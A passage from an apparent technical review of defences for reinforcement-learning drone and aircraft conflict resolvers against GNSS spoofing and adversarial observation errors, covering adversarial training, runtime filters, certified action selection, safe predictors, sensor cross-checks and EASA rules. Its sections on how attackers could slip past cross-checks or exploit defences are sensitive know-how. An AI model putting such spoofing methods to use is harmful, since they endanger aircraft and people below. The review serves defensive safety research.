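5. Discount old results, so that the choice can change when the attack does.
6. Raise the budget by 0.5 and repeat, up to 2.5.

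Step 2 needs the true observation as well as the false one. The simulator has both, but an aircraft under attack has only the false one.

Panda and Guo trained the policies with one moving obstacle and tested them with four, over 100 episodes of PGD attacks. They report that their method's average reward was about 50% higher than that of the existing methods. It also produced about 5% more conflict-free paths than adversarial training, and about 10% more than a method in which the adversary sometimes takes over the controls completely. The gain in safety is much smaller than the gain in reward, which also counts path length.

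Adversarial training had one advantage over switching, which was that the number of conflicts varied less from flight to flight. However, it earned a lower reward, and Panda and Guo conclude that it traded route efficiency for safety. They add that inefficient routes create an opportunity for other attacks. Wide detours would help an attacker who wants to keep a drone in the air longer, for example to hijack it.

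The comparison favours switching in two ways. First, the selection program was trained with budgets up to 2.5, while the baseline's adversarial training used only FGSM errors with a budget of 1.0. Second, the policy with α = 0.3 always had the smallest shift for budgets from 1.5 to 2.5, so it would have been the natural choice throughout the tests at 2.0 and 2.5. A run with that policy alone would be needed to show that switching helped at all in those tests.

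Panda and Guo call their method antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack. They conclude that the expected reward keeps rising at a positive rate indefinitely, which is impossible if the reward has an upper limit. The more modest part of their argument is sound in principle. If an attack stays the same for long enough, the selection program should settle on the policy that the attack disturbs least. This makes the best use of the existing policies without improving any of them.

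### Do the gains carry over to a different attack?

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* tests this by training on gradient attacks and testing on satellite navigation spoofing. The researchers start from the action-robust policy and raise the PGD budget from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25. At each stage, they adjust the critic until the distribution of its prediction errors under attack (the bracketed term in the Q-value update) resembles the one from the previous stage. The whole process took 2.35 hours. Steps of 1.0 or 2.0 gave lower rewards.

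In the main test, a fixed error shifted the drone's own position throughout the flight. The curriculum policy completed 99–100% of its missions, while the best robust baseline completed 20–24%. The ordinary DDPG policy did better than several robustly trained policies, though far worse than the curriculum policy. The researchers take this as evidence that robustness to one kind of error doesn't automatically carry over to another.

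These success rates don't measure safety, because a mission counts as a success if the drone reaches its destination within 500 steps, even if it had a conflict on the way. The study also gives no success rates without spoofing, so a baseline that failed under attack may have failed anyway. This is a real possibility for at least one baseline, which was trained to choose the same manoeuvre for every observation within a budget of 4.0, in an airspace about 10 units wide. A policy that fully did this would almost ignore its position and rarely reach its destination.

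The spoofing wasn't entirely new to the curriculum policy either. The researchers saved versions of the policy at budgets of 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 and kept the 4.0 version because of its results in a deconfliction test. The comparison they report used a fixed spoofing error. The three versions had similar average numbers of conflicts, so the choice of version probably explains little of the large gap in completed missions.

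A second test used the attack that makes nearby obstacles seem farther away. The false offset could reach 8 metres and had to build up gradually, as a cautious spoofer would make it do. At the median, the curriculum policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline. It also had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance, which the researchers attribute to a more accurate internal estimate of risk. But no policy can correct a false position without a second source of position data. A simpler explanation is that the policy keeps the drone farther from obstacles, where it receives less false data because the attack switches on only near them.

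The study also offers a certificate, a proof that performance under an unseen attack stays close to performance in training if the critic's prediction errors are distributed similarly in both. One step of the proof assumes that similar errors imply similar flight conditions. The standard theorem shows the converse, that similar conditions produce similar errors if the errors depend smoothly on the conditions. Two very different flight conditions can produce identical errors, for instance if the critic predicts both perfectly. The certificate therefore doesn't hold as stated, and the evidence for the method comes from the simulations.

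### Would random errors do as well?

Zongo and colleagues compared their resolver only with one trained on perfect data. They point out that this comparison can't show whether training on crafted errors works better than training on random noise.

Training on ordinary faults can also bring large gains. *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations* (Fremond, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a ground-based service that resolves conflicts for drones and air taxis. The perturbations were simulated positioning noise, lost communication and sensor defects. They were not computed to mislead the network, so the study is evidence about reliability, not about attacks.

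The best version, trained with several kinds of fault at once, had about a third as many critical safety violations as a version trained in ideal conditions, even when some of the traffic didn't cooperate with the service. It did somewhat worse when none of the other aircraft cooperated and they also changed their intentions in flight. Fremond and colleagues still consider it hazardous to mix drones with conventional aircraft under such a service, because it predicts conflicts only a short time ahead and leaves too little time to react, a limit that more robust training can't remove.

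The missing experiment would train three copies of the same resolver, one on perfect data, one on data with random errors and one on data with adversarial errors of the same size, then test all three under the same attacks. If the copy trained on random errors did nearly as well as the one trained on adversarial errors, designers could train with realistic noise instead of adversarial errors.

### Unseen attacks and attackers who adapt

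The studies use different simulators and count different things, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. The table shows what each study measured and how hard its test was. "Undefended" means a resolver without robust training.

| Method | Without attack or faults | Undefended, under attack or faults | Defended, under attack or faults | Attack new to the defence? | Attacker adapts to the defence? |
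|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-robust training, α = 0.1 | no conflict count given | not compared in this test | more conflicts than the three curriculum versions | yes, fixed spoofing | no |
| Switching (Panda and Guo) | no conflict count given | clearly more conflicts than with switching | about 5% more conflict-free paths than adversarial training | partly, PGD within familiar budgets, and random spoofing | not reported |
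| Curriculum | no success rate given | between the best robust baseline and the curriculum policy | 99–100% of missions completed | mostly, two kinds of spoofing | no |
| Closed-form adversary (Zongo and colleagues) | few NMACs, with or without the training | about 18 NMACs per episode at R = 0.95 | about 5 | no, only more frequent | not reported |
| Training on faults (Fremond and colleagues) | not given | three times the defended rate of critical violations | one third of the undefended rate | no crafted attack | no attacker |

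Only one row supports a rough estimate of how much safety adversarial training recovered. False observations raised the resolver's NMACs from almost none to 18 per episode without Zongo and colleagues' training, but only to 5 with it, so the training prevented about 13 of the 18. This estimate applies to the kind of false observations used in that training.

In the training loop, the false observations always come from the frozen teacher. Zongo and colleagues chose this so that the adversary would target the same weaknesses throughout, instead of changing along with the resolver. As a result, the resolver never trains against an attack on the weaknesses it develops later. An attacker who knows about the defence would use a different attack from the one in training. A stricter test would therefore recompute the gradient from the finished resolver, or train a new adversary against it.

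Switching between policies also lets an attacker target the program that selects them. If that program keeps learning in flight, an attacker could introduce one kind of error until the program settles on a policy, then change to an error that this policy handles badly. Giving old results less weight helps the program react sooner, but in a close encounter a delay of a few seconds may be too long.

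The curriculum study's moving spoofer adjusts during the flight by following the position of the nearest obstacle, but it uses the same rule against every policy and always makes the obstacle seem farther away. An attacker who had studied the curriculum policy might do better by making obstacles on one side seem closer, to push the drone towards a real obstacle on the other.

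## What can protect a learned resolver besides retraining it?

Adversarial training changes the network, but designers can also leave a trained network unchanged and add a program to handle false observations. The program can correct the observations before they reach the network or check the manoeuvre the network outputs.

### Filtering the manoeuvre or the observation

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested both approaches on the simulated delivery routes that Zongo and colleagues used for adversarial training. About 65 drones fly in each episode, and an NMAC again means two drones are less than 100 metres apart. The resolver had trained only on true observations.

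Each drone observes

o = (1 − R)·s + R·ξ

where s is the true state and ξ is a false state that differs from it by at most 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 m/s in speed. R sets the size of the error here, not how often it occurs. At R = 0.5, for example, every coordinate can be wrong by up to 30 metres. The errors are crafted, not natural. The simulated attacker makes other drones seem farther away than they are, and makes approaching drones seem to be moving apart. Headings stay correct.

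Both filters start by finding the most dangerous situation that could lie behind the observation. They measure danger with a barrier function, which for two drones a distance d apart and closing at speed c equals

h = d² − 100² − α·d·c

A low value means danger. The constant α sets the weight given to the closing speed, and was 5 seconds in the main test. The designer also chooses R_max, the largest error the filter allows for. With R_max = 0.7, the filter's calculation moves both drones 42 metres towards each other in each coordinate and adjusts their speeds by 1.4 m/s so that they close faster.

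The action filter then checks the resolver's manoeuvre. It permits only speed changes that let h fall by no more than 20% in the next second. Suppose that, after the correction, another drone is 200 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 12 m/s. The barrier value is 18,000, so it must stay at or above 14,400:

| Manoeuvre | h one second later | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 10,876 | no |
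| Hold speed | 14,064 | no |
| Slow down | 17,331 | yes |

If the resolver's output were to hold the drone's speed, the filter would slow the drone instead. If no manoeuvre passed, the filter would use the one that leaves h highest.

The observation filter gives the corrected observation to the resolver, and the drone carries out whatever manoeuvre the resolver selects.

### What the filters achieved

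The action filter did not measurably change the number of NMACs. With R_max at 0.7 or below, it rarely overrode the resolver. With R_max at 1.0, it overrode every decision when the real errors were small, but didn't prevent more NMACs. Raising α to 20 seconds made the results worse than with no filter. Zongo and Wei explain that the resolver has learned sequences of speed changes that work over many seconds, and a rule with a one-second lookahead interrupts them.

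The observation filter worked much better. These are the NMACs per episode with R_max = 0.7, over 100 episodes at each error level:

| R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The rate, averaged over the error levels, fell from 0.24 to 0.02. At R = 0, where the observations have no error, NMACs rose from two to eight. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine if the filter had no effect. But NMACs at R = 0 also increased when R_max was 1.0, so the filter probably does cause some when the observations are accurate.

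The filter needs a realistic R_max. With R_max set to 0.1, it gave little protection once R reached 0.25. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. Those values suit signal reflections better than attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to keep to the error level expected in an area. The filter also makes the drones slow down earlier and more often. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres, but the study doesn't measure the effect on flight time.

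At short range, the published correction formula can move the drones past each other because it always shifts them by the full amount. Suppose another drone appears 150 metres to the east and 10 metres to the north. Moving both drones by 42 metres in each coordinate puts it 66 metres east and 74 metres south, which is 99 metres away. In the real worst case, it is 66 metres due east. Unless the software limits the shift, the filter underestimates the danger between drones on the same route.

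The attack was also surprisingly mild. With errors at their full size, the ordinary resolver had 0.67 NMACs per episode, compared with about 18 in the earlier study of adversarial training, where 95% of its observations were false. Both studies set the same limits on position and speed errors, but the earlier attack also falsified headings and chose its errors from the gradient of the resolver's value estimate. The amount of traffic may have differed too. Zongo and Wei didn't test the filter against that stronger attack.

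They also did not combine the filter with a robustly trained resolver. They expect the two to complement each other, but the two could also conflict. The earlier training penalised the resolver for reacting to errors that make a situation look worse than it is, while the observation filter relies on the resolver reacting when a situation looks worse than it is.

The action filter's one remaining advantage is that its rule can come with a proof that drones stay apart whatever the network does. Zongo and Wei suggest this might justify using it where a regulator demands proof. However, the filter predicts only its own drone's speed change and assumes the others keep a constant speed. The NMACs in the tests show that the proof's conditions weren't always met.

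### Choosing the manoeuvre with the best worst case

A program can also use the network's own values to allow for errors. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose the action

a* = the action with the largest value of [ min over s within ε of the observation of Q(s, a) ]

For each action, the program calculates the lowest Q-value that any true state within the budget could produce, then takes the action with the highest such value.

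Suppose a resolver can fly straight on or turn, and observes only the distance x to another aircraft, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its (invented) Q-values are x for flying straight on and 0.25 + 0.5x for turning. The observed distance is 0.6, so an ordinary resolver flies straight on, with a value of 0.60 against 0.55. The table shows the lowest possible values for several assumed errors:

| Assumed error ε | Straight on, lowest value | Turn, lowest value | Choice at x = 0.6 | Turns whenever x is below |
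|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | straight on | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.525 | straight on | 0.55 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.475 | turn | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | turn | 1.00 |

If an attacker has added 0.15 to a true distance of 0.45, a resolver with ε = 0.15 turns, as it should. With ε = 0.5, the resolver turns away from aircraft at almost any distance, so it may never reach its destination.

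A real network is too complicated to find the exact minimum in time, so Everett and colleagues calculate a slightly lower value that is quick to compute. They first work out the range of the incoming sum z for every hidden unit. If z can range from −1 to 3, the unit could be active or inactive, and they replace it with two straight lines that enclose its output:

0.75z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

Replacing every undecided unit in this way makes the lower bound on a Q-value a linear function of the inputs. If its coefficients are A₁ to Aₙ, the worst observation error lowers the bound by ε·(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|). The largest shift an FGSM attacker can cause is the same kind of sum.

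The program also issues a certificate, an upper limit on how much value the chosen action could lose compared with the best action for the true state. In the example with ε = 0.15, the highest possible value of any action is 0.75 and the lowest value of turning is 0.475, so the certificate is 0.275. The largest real loss is smaller, 0.125, because those two values occur at different distances. The certificate also depends on the Q-values being correct, so if the network overestimates the safety of a turn everywhere, the calculation will contain the same error.

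Everett and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pong, a cart balancing a pole, and a robot avoiding a pedestrian, but not on aircraft. In the cart test, a crafted error of 0.075 reduced the average score from 200 to 105, and setting the method to assume an error of 0.1 restored it to 200. In the pedestrian test, larger assumed errors led to fewer collisions. The reward rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1 and dropped sharply above about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even with accurate observations.

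Each decision in the pedestrian test took 1.85 milliseconds instead of 0.30, which would be fast enough for a resolver that acts once a second. The attacks targeted the ordinary decision rule, not the cautious one. An attacker who knew about the defence might exploit its caution, for example by making distant aircraft seem slightly closer so that the resolver keeps turning away.

### Networks that cannot break a rule

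Designers can also build a safety rule into the network's structure. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, combine several smaller predictors, some of which can produce only permitted outputs. With a single rule that applies in a region A of the input space, the combined output is

F(x) = w(x)·G₀(x) + (1 − w(x))·G₁(x)

G₀ can produce any output, while G₁ can produce only outputs that obey the rule. The weight w is 0 inside A and approaches 1 far from it, so inside A the output comes from G₁ alone and obeys the rule even before training. With several rules, there is one predictor for each combination of rules that can apply together, and the weights exclude every predictor that could break a rule that applies.

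The proof requires that the average of two permitted outputs is also permitted. The natural rule for advisories, "this advisory must not score highest", doesn't meet that condition. Suppose "climb" is forbidden, and two predictors score climb, descend and level off as (5, 6, 0) and (5, 0, 6). Climb isn't the highest in either, but it is the highest in their average, (5, 3, 3). Mell and colleagues therefore enforce a stricter version of the rule that does meet the condition.

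They tested the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified model of the ACAS X version for crewed aircraft, which has nine vertical advisories. The rule forbids any advisory after which no later advisory could still prevent an NMAC. They trained networks for two of the possible previous advisories:

| Previous advisory | Network | Same advisory as the table | Inputs with a forbidden advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
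| Clear of conflict | standard | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | safe predictor | 96.69% | 0.00% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | standard | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | safe predictor | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The guarantee cost almost no accuracy, and with the climb advisory the safe predictor even matched the table slightly better.

Repairing an ordinary network offers less certainty. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses a common repair method. A program searches for an input that breaks the rule, adjusts the weights to remove the violation, and repeats until it finds no more violations. The method has repaired ACAS Xu networks, but Boetius and colleagues couldn't prove that it always finishes.

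A safe predictor applies its rules to the observed state, which an attacker can falsify. Suppose a rule forbids climbing when an intruder is up to 400 ft above the aircraft. If the intruder is 350 ft above and an attacker makes it appear 450 ft above, the rule doesn't apply to the observed state, and the network may advise a dangerous climb. This weakness is serious for this system because its rules depend on relative altitude, and transponders report altitude without authentication.

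A designer could enlarge each region by the largest expected error, so that the rule covers every observation a dangerous true state could produce. But enlarged regions can overlap. Suppose climbing is forbidden when the intruder is up to 400 ft above, descending is forbidden when it is up to 400 ft below, and the altitude error can be 200 ft. After enlargement, climbing is forbidden from 200 ft below to 600 ft above, and descending from 600 ft below to 200 ft above. Both are therefore forbidden when the intruder appears within 200 ft of the aircraft's own altitude. If levelling off is also unsafe, no advisory remains. Mell and colleagues leave robustness to adversarial errors for future work.

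### What could cross-checking sensors add?

All these defences need a limit on how wrong the observation can be. Comparing independent sensors can provide one, because a large disagreement reveals that something is wrong.

Suppose the errors in a drone's reported position have a standard deviation of 50 metres, and those of an onboard radar 20 metres. The difference between the two positions then has a standard deviation of √(50² + 20²) ≈ 54 metres. If the system makes one independent comparison a second and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or about 160 metres, ordinary noise would set off the alarm about every six minutes. At five standard deviations, false alarms would come about once every 20 days, but an attacker could shift the reported position by nearly 270 metres without setting off the alarm.

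Averaging the comparisons over 25 seconds would reduce both thresholds to a fifth of their values, 32 and 54 metres. Averaging catches the steady errors that pass most easily through a tracking filter, but 25 seconds may be too long in a close encounter. Slowly drifting sensor errors would also make averaging less effective.

The threshold determines how large an undetected error the other defences must handle. With R_max = 0.7, Zongo and Wei's observation filter allows for an error of 42 metres in each coordinate, so an undetected shift of 150 metres would be far too large for it.

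Several attacks would pass a cross-check:

- **A small shift.** Any error below the threshold passes, including one that grows slowly up to that point.
- **A shared source.** Two reports that both rely on satellite navigation can agree and both be wrong.
- **Hostile flying.** Every sensor correctly reports an aircraft that is really there.
- **A phantom that the system treats as real.** Radar would find nothing at its position, but radar can also miss a small drone, so a cautious designer may have the resolver avoid it anyway.

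Headings illustrate the problem of independence. Zongo and Wei assume that headings are correct because they come from compasses and inertial sensors. But a drone learns its neighbours' headings from radio broadcasts, so an attacker could falsify them by forging the broadcasts. Zongo and Wei warn that a false heading could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing one and defeat the filter. They suggest visual odometry, which estimates motion from camera images, as an additional source.

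### What does the European regulator ask for?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published non-binding concept papers on machine learning and is now turning this guidance into rules. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* describes the papers as giving applicants early notice of EASA's "possible expectations". Issue 02 covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. It develops learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that a trained system meets its requirements, alongside explainability and ethics.

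EASA's guidance covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 (advanced automation) only in a draft of Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). At Level 3, a person may be remote or absent during the operation. An ACAS Xu network that advises a remote pilot would probably fall under Level 1 or 2, while a drone that resolves conflicts by itself would probably fall under Level 3.

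The proposed rules lag behind the guidance. EASA published a first set, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, including those that use supervised and unsupervised learning. The consultation closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

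As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act applies to civil aviation mainly through aviation legislation, and EASA presents its proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 15, in that section, requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which include adversarial perturbations. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test.

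EASA's summary of the proposal promises detailed specifications for trustworthy AI but doesn't mention adversarial testing, so it's unclear whether applicants will have to do any. A useful requirement would state the largest error to test, in feet, degrees and seconds, and which inputs an attacker can falsify. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass by testing only errors too small to matter.
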